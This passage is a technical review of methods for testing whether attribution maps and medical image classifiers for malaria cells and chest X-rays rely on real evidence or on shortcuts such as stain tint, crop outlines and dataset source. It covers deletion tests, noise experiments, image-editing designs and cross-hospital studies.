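A cell image with black squares on it is unlike anything in the training set. If the network's output drops, the squares may have covered important evidence, or the network may be responding unpredictably to an unfamiliar image.

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much this matters on 116 breast scans kept out of training. They computed attribution maps for a transformer, a network that compares image patches, and ran the deletion test with several ways of removing a patch. The table shows some of the deletion areas, averaged over three classes.

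| Order of removal | Black patches | Lowest brightness in the scan | Patch excluded inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.336 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM was hardly better than random order. All the areas in that column are close to a third, which is roughly what to expect from a three-class network that has stopped responding to the scan. Excluding patches inside the network increased Grad-CAM's advantage from 0.008 to 0.176.

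Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of the methods depends on how the patches are removed. The evidence for this is weaker at the top of the ranking, where the two best methods differ by at most 0.010 and their confidence intervals overlap. It is much more convincing for the difference between Grad-CAM and random order, which shrinks sharply when the removal method changes. Their network classified only 57 per cent of the scans correctly, which limits how far the results apply to more accurate classifiers.

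*AttributionLab* (2023) tested the objection in an artificial setting, using a network the researchers had designed. Insertion and deletion ranked the attribution methods less accurately when the network had not been prepared for masked images. Because the researchers knew which pixels the network used, this is strong evidence that unfamiliar images affect the scores.

Researchers have tried several remedies:

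- Retraining: *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability*, a 2020 study of masking methods, uses a test known as ROAR. It removes the highest-ranked pixels from the training images and trains new classifiers on what is left. The masked images are then familiar, but the test describes the new classifiers and not the original. The shape of the masks can also reveal the label if they form compact spots on infected cells and scattered specks on healthy ones.
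- Weighting: *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* multiplies the probability at each step by a score for how normal the masked image looks. If abnormal images score low, this also lowers the deletion area, which counts as good. Dividing by the sum of the scores would avoid rewarding maps for producing strange images.
- Matching noise: *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) fills the removed area with noise calculated separately for each image, to keep the result as close as possible to the training images.
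- Excluding patches inside the network: this worked well for Poolpol and colleagues, but it relies on the way transformers process patches, so it isn't available for ordinary convolutional networks.

Blurring is a common choice, but it may not remove a parasite, because a blurred ring is still visible as a purple smudge. In the noise experiments described below, four malaria classifiers still labelled 83 to 91 per cent of the cells correctly after the researchers blurred the whole image with a 21-pixel filter. As in the occlusion test, nearby cytoplasm is a safer fill.

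Even with a suitable fill, the scores don't fully measure faithfulness. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd map that can outperform the best methods on existing scores. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that a high insertion score shows only that the restored pixels are enough to produce the prediction along that particular sequence of masked images. The network may process the complete image differently.

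### 196 patches on malaria cells

Kanamugire and Djoumessi applied insertion and deletion tests to malaria classifiers in 2026. They trained ResNet-18, MobileNetV3, EfficientNet-B0 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The models' accuracies ranged from 95.8 to 96.4 per cent, and the differences were not statistically significant.

They tested Grad-CAM, Score-CAM, integrated gradients and SHAP on 100 images that all the networks had classified correctly. They divided each 224-pixel crop into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. For comparison, they restored or removed the patches in five random orders per image. They left the transformer out of this test because the map methods were designed for convolutional networks.

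Kanamugire and Djoumessi report that all four methods beat random order on all three convolutional networks. They plot the random orders only for insertion and don't give the areas under the curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. Still, the comparison is much better evidence than three attractive heat maps, because it shows that the highlighted patches affect the output.

Random order is a weak baseline, however. A typical ring touches about 9 to 16 of the 196 patches, and a random order restores them gradually. Software that ranked patches from dark to light, without using the network, would restore most parasites early and probably beat random order too. Score-CAM also has a small advantage in the insertion test because it chooses its weights by running the network on partly masked images. Comparisons with a dark-to-light order and with maps from a randomised network would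 show whether the methods reveal anything specific to the trained classifier.

Kanamugire and Djoumessi started their insertion curves from a blank image filled with a mean value, and write that the probability of the correct class was then near zero. With only two classes, a network that gives the blank image almost no chance of being infected must be almost certain that it is uninfected. For a healthy cell, the curve would then start near 1 and have almost no room to rise. Kanamugire and Djoumessi probably used mostly infected cells for their curves, although they don't report the mix. Insertion and deletion can reveal little about healthy cells unless the network is undecided about the blank image.

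They also compared pairs of methods by rescaling both maps to run from 0 to 1, subtracting one from the other, and marking pixels where the difference was more than one standard deviation above its average. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM disagreed over large connected regions, often at the parasite's boundary or inside it, while integrated gradients and SHAP disagreed in scattered dots. This rule marks some pixels even if the maps are nearly identical, so the pictures show where two methods disagree most, not how much.

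All three convolutional networks end in a 7 by 7 grid for crops of this size. If Kanamugire and Djoumessi took their maps from the last layer, the maps can't reliably distinguish the edge of a typical ring from its interior. Their suggestion that ResNet-18 relies more on the chromatin inside the parasite needs a test that changes the chromatin.

Kanamugire and Djoumessi used five stratified folds, which balance the two classes but don't keep each patient's cells in the same fold. *EMFE* (2026), another study of the same collection, grouped every fold by patient.

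Kanamugire and Djoumessi also describe 27,560 training images and 15,832 test images. The catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists no separate test set for the 27,558 NIH cell images. The training set therefore appears to be the whole collection plus two files, in which case the test images must come from somewhere else or repeat cells from the training set. Kanamugire and Djoumessi don't say where they came from. If they are copies, the experiments on test images used cells that the networks had been trained on.

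### Maps under noise

Kanamugire and Djoumessi added noise to images of 100 correctly classified cells, 50 from each class, to imitate poor photographs. They compared each network's accuracy and average confidence on the noisy images with its results on the clean ones, which were 100 per cent and about 97 per cent. The table gives their results for two strengths of Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel's brightness by a random amount. Strength is given as the standard deviation of the shift.

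| Network | Accuracy, 0.10 | Confidence, 0.10 | Accuracy, 0.50 | Confidence, 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90% | 90% | 73% | 85% |
| MobileNetV3 | 95% | 92% | 70% | 74% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 98% | 91% | 51% | 69% |
| ViT-B/16 | 92% | 90% | 57% | 83% |

Kanamugire and Djoumessi conclude that confidence falls faster than accuracy, so a clinic could use low confidence to decide when to ask for human review. But with the strongest Gaussian noise, accuracy fell faster than confidence in all four networks. The transformer was wrong on 43 per cent of the cells, but its average confidence was still 83 per cent.

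That figure doesn't fit their definition of confidence either. They define it as the probability given to the correct class, which is at most 50 per cent for a misclassified cell. With 57 per cent accuracy, the average could be no higher than 0.57 + 0.43 × 0.5, or 78.5 per cent. They probably recorded the probability of whichever class the network chose, which would mean the transformer was often confident when it was wrong.

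They also measured how much noise changed the Grad-CAM maps, using the rank correlation between the map of a clean image and the map of its noisy copy. The correlation stayed above 0.9 under mild noise and fell as the noise increased. The results section says that the maps deteriorated along with predictive performance, which is hard to reconcile with the discussion's claim that they became unreliable while accuracy often held up.

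An attribution map and a prediction can change at different noise levels. With 5 per cent of pixels turned black or white, all four networks still labelled at least 98 per cent of the cells correctly. If a map shifts at that level, it might look convincing beside a correct prediction, and a clinician would not know that it had changed. This is a good reason not to use such a map to check the classification of a poor photograph.

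A faithful map should change if noise makes the network use different evidence, even if the prediction stays correct. A map that never changes might not depend on the network. Kanamugire and Djoumessi report that the transformer's Grad-CAM map stayed on the chromatin dot under Gaussian noise, although the strongest noise reduced the transformer's accuracy to 57 per cent.

An occlusion test on both copies of the image can help tell these cases apart. If the patches that affect the output move with the map, the network is using different parts of the image. If the map moves but those patches don't, the map method is probably at fault.

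### Comparisons with radiologists' outlines

Chest X-ray researchers ran some of these checks several years before the malaria studies. In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) tested eight map methods on X-rays with pneumonia or pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung). They compared the maps with expert annotations, randomised the networks' weights, and checked whether retrained networks produced similar maps.

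Every method failed at least one of the tests. Five of the eight failed the randomisation test on the pneumothorax images, and two failed it on the pneumonia images. The maps were also worse at locating disease than networks trained specifically for that task. This comparison is a little unfair, because those networks had learned from marked locations and the classifiers had only seen labels for whole images.

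*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven methods with radiologists' outlines of ten conditions. Other radiologists marked the same images to provide a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on small, complicated or repeated abnormalities. It may have the same problem with malaria images, because a young ring-stage parasite is small and one cell may contain several.

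Neither result shows that the maps misrepresented their networks, because a map that misses the disease may accurately show that the network used something else in the X-ray. Arun and colleagues' randomisation test checks whether a map reflects its network more directly than either group's comparison with outlines does.

Later medical studies have focused more on changing the image. Poolpol and colleagues found in 2026 that most class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in malignant scans, although their deletion areas differed considerably. *AgroVisNet*, a 2026 study of leaf diseases, shows that a combined check needs little extra work. It compares deletion and insertion curves with a random control on 200 images, and randomises the final part of its network, after which the Grad-CAM maps become almost uniform. A malaria study could do the same with its test cells.

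### Single diagnoses and audits

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues against relying on explanations of individual decisions. A heat map shows where the important pixels are but not what the network found there. Clinicians tend to assume that the network used the feature they would have used themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues instead recommend thorough testing on new patients, and they oppose requiring explanations for medical AI.

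The usual reply is that maps are useful for auditing a network during development, and Ghassemi and colleagues accept this use. A developer can examine hundreds of maps, notice that the maps for many false alarms highlight platelets, and then test the network on more cells with platelets. The map only has to suggest a good experiment, so an error about one cell does not lead to a patient receiving the wrong treatment.

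Producing more maps doesn't correct a systematic error. If a method outlines the darkest object in every cell, a thousand of its maps will contain the same error. An audit therefore needs a method that has passed a randomisation test on the network being audited, and someone has to check the features it highlights by changing the image.

The case against using a map in a single diagnosis is particularly strong for malaria cells, because a microscopist can look at the crop and judge within seconds whether it contains a parasite. The map adds little to that judgement, and a bright spot on a stain deposit could make it worse.

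## Testing for reliance on stain, background and other artefacts

An attribution map can accurately reflect how a network classifies an image and still barely show a shortcut. The clearest example is the overall colour of the stain, which isn't confined to one part of the image. Detecting reliance on it requires experiments that change the colour without changing the parasite.

### Cues without a location

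Suppose a network computes d, the infected score minus the uninfected score, by starting at −5, adding 4 if the crop contains a parasite, and adding 3 if the slide has the bluish tint seen in most slides from infected patients. These numbers are invented.

| Cell | Slide | d | Probability of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | Bluish | 2 | 88% |
| Uninfected | Bluish | −2 | 12% |
| Uninfected | Pinkish | −5 | 1% |
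| Infected | Pinkish | −1 | 27% |

If only healthy donors have pinkish slides, the collection contains no infected cells on pinkish slides, and the network classifies every cell in it correctly. At a clinic whose stain comes out pinker, the network would miss every infected cell.

A perfectly faithful map of the infected cell on the bluish slide might use a grid of 196 squares. The parasite's 4 units would fall on about 9 squares, or 0.44 each, while the tint's 3 units would spread over all 196, or 0.015 each. The tint supplies 43 per cent of the evidence for infection, but the squares away from the parasite would be only 3 per cent as bright as the map's peak. Most colour scales would show those squares as empty, and a threshold of 15 per cent would delete them.

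The argument against relying on location has these premises:

1. An attribution map divides credit among places in the image.
2. A slide's tint is present everywhere in the crop, so a faithful map spreads the credit for it thinly.
3. A parasite is small, so a faithful map concentrates the credit for it in a few squares.
4. A network that uses both the parasite and the tint therefore produces nearly the same map as a network that uses only the parasite.
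5. So a map centred on the parasite can't show that the network ignores the tint.

Premise 2 is the easiest to dispute. A network might measure the tint mainly at the cell's rim, where the contrast is high. The map would then be bright there, and a reader would probably mistake this for reliance on the cell's edge. Adding up the faint credit outside the parasite, which comes to 2.9 of the 7 units here, might also help detect reliance on the tint. But ordinary noise produces similar faint credit, so a large total is only a reason to test whether the network relies on colour.

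Even a localised cue can be hard to identify, because a purple stain deposit and a chromatin dot can produce the same compact bright spot on an attribution map. Delahunt and colleagues report that field slides vary widely in the number and type of such artefacts.

Maps are much better at exposing artefacts that lie away from the parasite, such as debris, the edge of the crop or a piece of a neighbouring cell. *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* shows an example where Grad-CAM highlighted a staining artefact at the crop's boundary while LIME highlighted the parasite's cytoplasm. This is a good reason to suspect that the artefact affected the prediction, and painting over it would show whether it did.

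### Two studies of chest X-rays

The best-known medical case in which attribution maps helped expose a shortcut involves networks trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined networks whose positive and negative training images came from different sources. The maps highlighted text markers and image borders as well as the lungs. The researchers also used a generative network to make negative images look positive, which revealed further differences between the sources. The classifiers did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

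Text markers and borders have a definite place outside the lungs, so they can be located on an attribution map. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) removed most cues of that kind and trained networks to identify which of four public collections a chest X-ray came from. They drew 100,000 images from each collection, cropped them to the lungs, and put black patches over the top corners, where markers usually appear. ResNet-50 still reached an average F1 score of 99.3 (a combination of precision and recall, on which guessing would score about 25). No patient had images in both the training and test sets.

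The heat maps for these cropped images centred on the lungs and heart. A radiologist might have found the same maps reassuring if they had come from a pneumonia classifier, but this network had learned nothing about disease except what helped it identify which collection an image came from. The crops contained little besides lungs and heart, so the maps had few other places to highlight. Maps for a crop with one red cell and one parasite are limited in the same way.

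### Changing one feature at a time

An image-editing experiment changes only one feature of a crop and measures the resulting change in d. The table gives the result expected from a network that follows a single rule. Experiments marked "Proposal" are described here as designs, without malaria results.

| Experiment | Parasite's own signs | Any dark speck | Slide tint | Crop outline | Status on malaria images |
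|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the parasite and fill in cytoplasm | d falls | d falls | No change | No change | Partly run, as an occlusion test |
| Paste a parasite into a clean cell | d rises | d rises | No change | No change | Run on thick smears for another purpose |
| Paste a stain deposit into a clean cell | Little change | d rises | No change | No change | Proposal |
| Shift the colour towards the healthy donors' slides | Little change | Little change | d falls | No change | Colour shifts run on cells, mixed with other damage; normalisation run on thick smears |
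| Cut the crop wider or tighter | No change | No change | Little change | d changes | Proposal |
| Train a new network on outlines alone | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Accuracy above 50% | Proposal |

A real network probably combines several rules, so the size of each change in d matters.

### Erasing and pasting

To erase a parasite, the researcher replaces the area a microscopist has outlined with plain cytoplasm from elsewhere in the same cell, softening the edge so that no seam shows. As a control, the researcher replaces an equally large area of healthy cytoplasm in the same way. The occlusion test in the 2018 National Library of Medicine study was a rough version of this experiment.

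The next step is to compare the edited cells with healthy cells from the same slides. Suppose that infected cells average d = 5, healthy cells −4, and edited cells −1. Erasing the parasite has then removed 6 of the 9 units separating infected from healthy cells. The slide's tint can't explain the other 3, because both groups share it. They may come from traces of the parasite outside the drawn outline, from Maurer's clefts, from a difference in how the software cropped the cells, or from the editing itself. The control gives an estimate of the editing's effect.

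Pasting objects into images of healthy cells can show whether a classifier tells parasites from other dark specks. The researcher cuts out a ring-stage parasite and pastes it into a healthy cell from the same slide, then does the same with a real stain deposit of similar size and colour. The National Library of Medicine's labelled photographs of full smears are a convenient source. Pasting in a patch of plain cytoplasm measures the effect of the edge that pasting leaves.

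The figures below are invented. They show average results for two networks that might have identical accuracy and identical maps on infected cells.

| Pasted into a healthy cell | Network A: d | Network A: probability | Network B: d | Network B: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −4.0 | 2% | −4.0 | 2% |
| Plain cytoplasm | −3.5 | 3% | −3.5 | 3% |
| Ring-stage parasite | 3.0 | 95% | 3.0 | 95% |
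| Stain deposit | −2.5 | 8% | 2.0 | 88% |

The researcher first subtracts the 0.5 that the seam alone adds. The ring then adds 6.5 in both networks, while the deposit adds 1.0 in network A and 5.5 in network B. Network B has mostly learned to find dark purple specks. Pasting the chromatin dot without its loop of cytoplasm would show whether network A needs the combination that microscopists look for.

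Bitew and colleagues pasted parasites into malaria images to imitate mixed infections, not to look for shortcuts. They blended a *P. falciparum* ring and a *P. vivax* trophozoite into each of 44 parasite-free crops from thick smears. Without its special output for mixed infections, their system classified 34 of the resulting images as *P. falciparum*, 6 as *P. vivax*, 4 as mixed and none as parasite-free. It normally classified 91 per cent of parasite-free crops correctly, which suggests that it would have classified about 40 of the 44 backgrounds as parasite-free before the pasting.

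Bitew and colleagues' test with pasted parasite crops is modest evidence that the classifier responds to parasites wherever they appear. They did not paste in stain deposits or plain background for comparison, so the classifier may have responded to any dark object or to the blended edges of the crops. Their counts for the full system also add up to only 38, although there were 44 crops.

### Shifting the colour

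A common way to change the tint is Reinhard normalisation, which Bitew and colleagues used when training their classifiers. It gives an image the average colour and the spread of colours of a chosen target. For each colour channel,

x_new = (x − μ_source) · σ_target / σ_source + μ_target,

where μ is the channel's mean and σ its standard deviation.

When applied to single cells, this formula can create the kind of colour difference it is meant to remove. Suppose cytoplasm has a brightness of 0.8 in one channel, a parasite has a brightness of 0.3, and the parasite covers 20 per cent of the cell. The infected cell then has an average brightness of 0.7, while a healthy cell on the same slide averages 0.8. Shifting both cells to an average of 0.8 raises the infected cell's cytoplasm to 0.9. Its cytoplasm is now paler than the healthy cell's, and a network trained on such images could learn this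 difference as a shortcut. It is safer to calculate the mean and spread from all the healthy cells on a slide, or from the full photograph, and apply the same correction to every crop from that slide.

A colour shift can also reduce accuracy by making the parasite harder to see. If the image turns so blue that the parasite's cytoplasm no longer stands out, a microscopist would miss the parasite too. The shift should therefore stay within the range of colours found in the collection, and someone should check that the parasites are still visible.

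Comparing colour shifts in different directions provides a more specific test. If the network uses the healthy donors' tint as a sign of health, moving a cell's colour towards that tint should lower d in both infected and uninfected cells, and an equal shift in another direction should have less effect. If shifts in all directions lower accuracy equally, the network is probably just sensitive to unfamiliar colours.

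*MalariaNet* includes a test with simulated colour casts on images from patients outside the training data, but it mixes them with noise, blur and low resolution. Each of the test's six levels sets the probability that an image receives each kind of damage. From the clean images to the worst level, accuracy fell by 18.8 percentage points for ResNet-18, 21.8 for MalariaNet and 28.6 for SingleStream. The fall for a given network typically varied by 5 to 9 points between training runs. These results don't isolate the effect of colour, since blur alone could hide a chromatin dot. Repeating the test on the same trained networks with only the colour cast would take little work.

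### Changing the crop and its outline

The NIH crops show each cell on a black background, so the network can use the shape of the black area. Testing for this involves changing the margin around the cell. The published crop is enough for a tighter cut, but a wider one needs the original smear photograph, because the crop has no pixels beyond the cell's outline. A change of a few pixels should barely affect d as long as the parasite stays whole and no neighbouring cell comes into view. If d changes steadily with the margin, even in healthy cells, the network is probably using the outline or the amount of black.

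In another version, the researcher places the contents of an infected cell inside the outline of an uninfected cell of similar size, and vice versa. A network that ignores outlines should give each cell's contents about the same d as before.

Training a new network on outlines alone tests whether the collection contains an outline cue to infection. The researcher paints every cell white on its black background, which removes the parasite, the stain and the cytoplasm, and trains a network on the resulting silhouettes, with different patients in the training and test sets. With equal numbers of infected and uninfected cells, guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. If the network also scores 50 per cent, the outline is unlikely to be an important shortcut. If it scores 65 per cent, the collection contains an outline cue, but the original network may not be using it. The margin and exchange experiments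 can test whether it does.

Dack and Dai's X-ray study shows how much information outlines can hold. They reduced each X-ray to thin white lines around 14 structures, and ResNet-50 still identified which of four collections it came from with an F1 score of 88.6. This doesn't prove that the cue was an artefact, because the patients in each collection may have differed in age or build. The segmentation program that drew the lines may also have made different errors in each collection. A network given only silhouettes of blood cells might likewise detect real changes in the shape of cells that hold older parasites. Testing it separately on cells with young rings would help to check this, since these parasites change the cell's shape least.

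The same approach works for slide colour. In *Assessing Generalization Capabilities of Malaria Diagnostic Models from Thin Blood Smears*, Guillon, Biga and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish NIH smear photographs from those taken at a hospital in another country. Using 100 photographs with parasites, it reached an accuracy of 0.95, against 0.42 for a baseline without useful information. The model probably used differences in stain, lighting and camera, but the hospital's patients also had several species of malaria parasite, so it may have used differences between the parasites too.

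A test closer to the NIH cell problem would train a network on uninfected cells alone to predict whether each came from a healthy donor or an infected patient. If it succeeds on people left out of training, that suggests the donors' slides share a recognisable appearance, which the malaria classifier could have learned as a sign of health. The network could also succeed by detecting parasites that the labeller missed in patients' cells.

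### Planting a shortcut on purpose

All these experiments require the researcher to suspect a particular artefact already. To test whether maps would reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects, a researcher can plant one. For example, they can add a small grey dot to the corner of 95 per cent of the infected training crops and 5 per cent of the uninfected ones, then train a network as usual. They do the same for a second network, using a slight blue tint instead of the dot, and train a third on unaltered images.

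The next step is to confirm that the first two networks learned the planted cue. Adding the cue to uninfected test cells should raise d sharply. If it doesn't, the network doesn't use the cue, and a map that doesn't highlight it is correct.

Readers who know nothing about the planted cues then examine maps from all three networks and write down what they think each network uses. If the method is useful, most of them should find the dot. Given the argument above, we should expect few to find the tint. The network trained on unaltered images is a control, because readers who suspect a problem in every network would otherwise appear to have detected all the planted ones.

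*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) used controls of this kind on images that included hand X-rays. The researchers planted visible cues, such as a text tag or a stripe, and a less visible background blur. They then tested attribution maps and two other kinds of explanation. The methods were ineffective when the user didn't already know which artefact to look for, especially with the blur. Attribution maps also sometimes indicated reliance on an artefact that the network did not use.

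Someone who suspects the grey dot will choose crops that contain it and look at the corner, but someone unaware of it may look only at clean crops, where even a perfect map can't show it. The study therefore gives a good reason to start an audit with a list of suspected artefacts, based on how staff stained, photographed and cropped the slides, and to test each one by editing images. The list can still miss something, and planted cues are often simpler than natural ones, so a method that finds a grey dot may not find every artefact.

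### Four degrees of confounding

In *The effect of dataset confounding on predictions of deep neural networks*, Garcia Santa Cruz, Husch and Hertel studied how strongly an artefact must correlate with the label before it harms a model's predictions. For their pneumonia dataset, they combined chest X-rays of children aged one to five from a hospital in Guangzhou with adult X-rays from the RSNA Pneumonia Detection Challenge, whose images come from a US collection.

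With total confounding, all the training images with pneumonia came from one age group and all the healthy ones from the other. With strong confounding, 95 per cent of the images followed that pattern, and with light confounding, 85 per cent did. The balanced training set had equal numbers of all four combinations of age group and diagnosis. Each unbalanced design had two versions, one with mostly sick children and healthy adults and the other with the reverse. The researchers tested every network on the same balanced set of held-out images.

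The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy in per cent, calculated from the reported rates for sick and healthy patients and averaged over the two versions.

| Training data | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 92.4 | 70.7 |
| Light confounding | 91.5 | 55.5 |
| Strong confounding | 85.5 | 50.6 |
| Total confounding | 51.1 | 50.2 |

The confounded networks did well on validation images with the same imbalance as the training data, and their scores tended to rise with the degree of confounding. DenseNet-121 and SqueezeNet gave almost the same results, so choosing another network would not have helped. The results table seems to swap the labels of the two versions, because it lists the network trained on sick children as the one that called nearly all children healthy. Averaging the two versions avoids this problem.

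The rankings within each age group are even more informative for reading maps. Under strong confounding, a randomly chosen child with pneumonia still scored higher than a healthy child about 98 per cent of the time. Under total confounding the figure was 81 per cent in one version and 77 per cent in the other, although accuracy was close to chance. The network had evidently learned something about pneumonia in children, but the source of the image shifted all the scores so far that most children landed on the same side of the threshold. A map of such a network might well highlight the diseased part of the lung, but this is a guess, because Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues made no maps.

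They call the confounder "age", but acknowledge that scanners and image processing also differed between the two collections. The experiment therefore shows the effect of mixing sources, whatever the network used to tell them apart.

The NIH cell images don't match any of the four designs. Healthy donors supplied perhaps half of the uninfected cells, which is milder than light confounding. But they supplied no infected cells, so the dataset has no parasites on donors' slides, as in total confounding. A researcher can create this missing combination by pasting the same parasites into uninfected cells from donors and from infected patients, matching the parasites' colour to each slide. If d rises to about 3 in the patients' cells but only to 0 in the donors' cells, something about the donors' slides is lowering it.

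### Slides from other hospitals

Image editing tests one suspected cue at a time, whereas slides from another hospital can differ in many ways at once. Guillon and colleagues (2024) trained a detector on the NIH smear photographs and tested it at three hospitals. The detector found all the red cells, marked the infected ones, and classified a photograph as positive if it had marked any.

| Test photographs | Photographs classified correctly | Infected cells found | Uninfected cells classified correctly |
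|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 89.2% | 79.6% | 99.77% |
| Hospital A | 66.2% | 38.8% | 99.65% |
| Hospital B | 83.8% | 62.1% | 98.92% |
| Hospital C | 80.7% | 52.4% | 99.26% |

At Hospital A the detector missed many more parasites but raised few extra false alarms. Guillon and colleagues attribute the extra misses to the detector giving lower confidence scores on unfamiliar photographs. They counted a cell as infected only if its score exceeded 0.5, so they discarded some parasites that the detector had found. A lower threshold might recover many of them without retraining.

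Adding 671 photographs from Hospital A to the training data raised accuracy there to 92.0 per cent, and adding 200 did almost as well. Retraining only the last layer on 200 photographs also improved accuracy significantly. The earlier layers must therefore have already responded to something useful in Hospital A's parasites, so it is less likely that the original detector had learned only the look of the NIH slides.

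Guillon, Biga and colleagues (2025) found a similar fall in a follow-up with five sites, *Towards Field-Ready AI-based Malaria Diagnosis*. A detector trained at the first site found nearly 80 per cent of infected cells there and under 40 per cent at the second. The second site has 193 patients and 965 photographs, 612 of them with parasites, exactly the numbers for the NIH photographs in the 2024 study. The NIH photographs are therefore almost certainly the unfamiliar ones this time, so the problem is not limited to detectors trained on them.

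Overall accuracy reflects little of this loss, because nearly all red cells are uninfected. On average across the five sites, the first site's detector classified 98.2 per cent of cells correctly but found only 57.2 per cent of infected ones. Training on all the sites together raised these figures to 98.8 and 84.3 per cent.

At the third site, the detectors raised more false alarms. Guillon and colleagues suggest that the detectors mistook stains in parasite-free photographs for parasites. An editing experiment can check this by painting over the stains in those photographs or pasting them into clean ones from another site.

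*MalariaNet* reports the opposite error. Networks trained on the NIH cells detected most infected cells in an outside collection of *P. vivax* images, but the MalariaNet network correctly classified only 37.2 per cent of the uninfected cells. A version without its fixed stain-colour filter correctly classified 62.3 per cent, and Hou and colleagues suspect that the filter was too specific to the NIH stain. The comparison is weak evidence for this because the networks were trained on cells that had not been separated by patient.

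The largest reported fall is on thick smears. Issah, Seidu and Mukamakuza (2026), in *Detection versus Instance Segmentation for Multi-Species Malaria Diagnosis*, trained detectors on 2,739 Rwandan images and tested them on collections from Ghana and Nigeria. On the Rwandan images, their best detector had a mean average precision of 0.888 on a scale from 0 to 1, where detections counted as correct if their IoU with the annotated region was at least 0.5. The abstract confirms the drop of more than 80 per cent that Bitew and colleagues cite, but doesn't specify which measure fell. If it was mean average precision and the drop is relative to the Rwandan score, the score fell to below 0.18.

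Before running the detector, Issah and colleagues also tried to match the scale of the images and to correct the stain, using white blood cells as a colour reference. These cells are a sensible choice because their nuclei take up the stain much as parasite nuclei do. Detection of white blood cells improved by up to 45 per cent on the Ghanaian images, but detection of *P. falciparum* stayed critically low on both outside collections.

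Stain colour can't be ruled out as the problem, because a correction that suits large, dark nuclei may not restore the faint cytoplasm of a small ring. The outside images may also have been less sharp. Annotators in different countries may draw their boxes differently, which matters a lot for tiny parasites. On a box 20 pixels wide, moving a detection 5 pixels both sideways and down reduces the IoU from 1 to 0.39, so a detector can find the parasite and still have the detection counted as wrong. Issah and colleagues found that an extra output for small objects improved results on the Rwandan images but made them worse elsewhere. They think it had probably overfitted to how staff had acquired the Rwandan images, which is plausible, but the drop elsewhere doesn't establish it.

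To isolate a cause, researchers have to remove most of the differences between the hospitals. Photographing the same slides with both hospitals' microscopes tests the effect of imaging, because the blood, stain and parasites stay the same. If performance still falls, neither the parasite species nor the stain can be responsible. Making two smears from one blood sample and staining them at different pH values tests the effect of the stain. Having one microscopist annotate images from both sites removes differences in labelling.

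DeGrave and colleagues warn that a shortcut may keep working in new hospitals, so a good result at another hospital doesn't rule one out. A classifier that relies on stain tint, for example, could still do well if the second hospital also stained healthy volunteers' slides separately from patients' slides. It is safer to test on infected and uninfected cells from the same slides.
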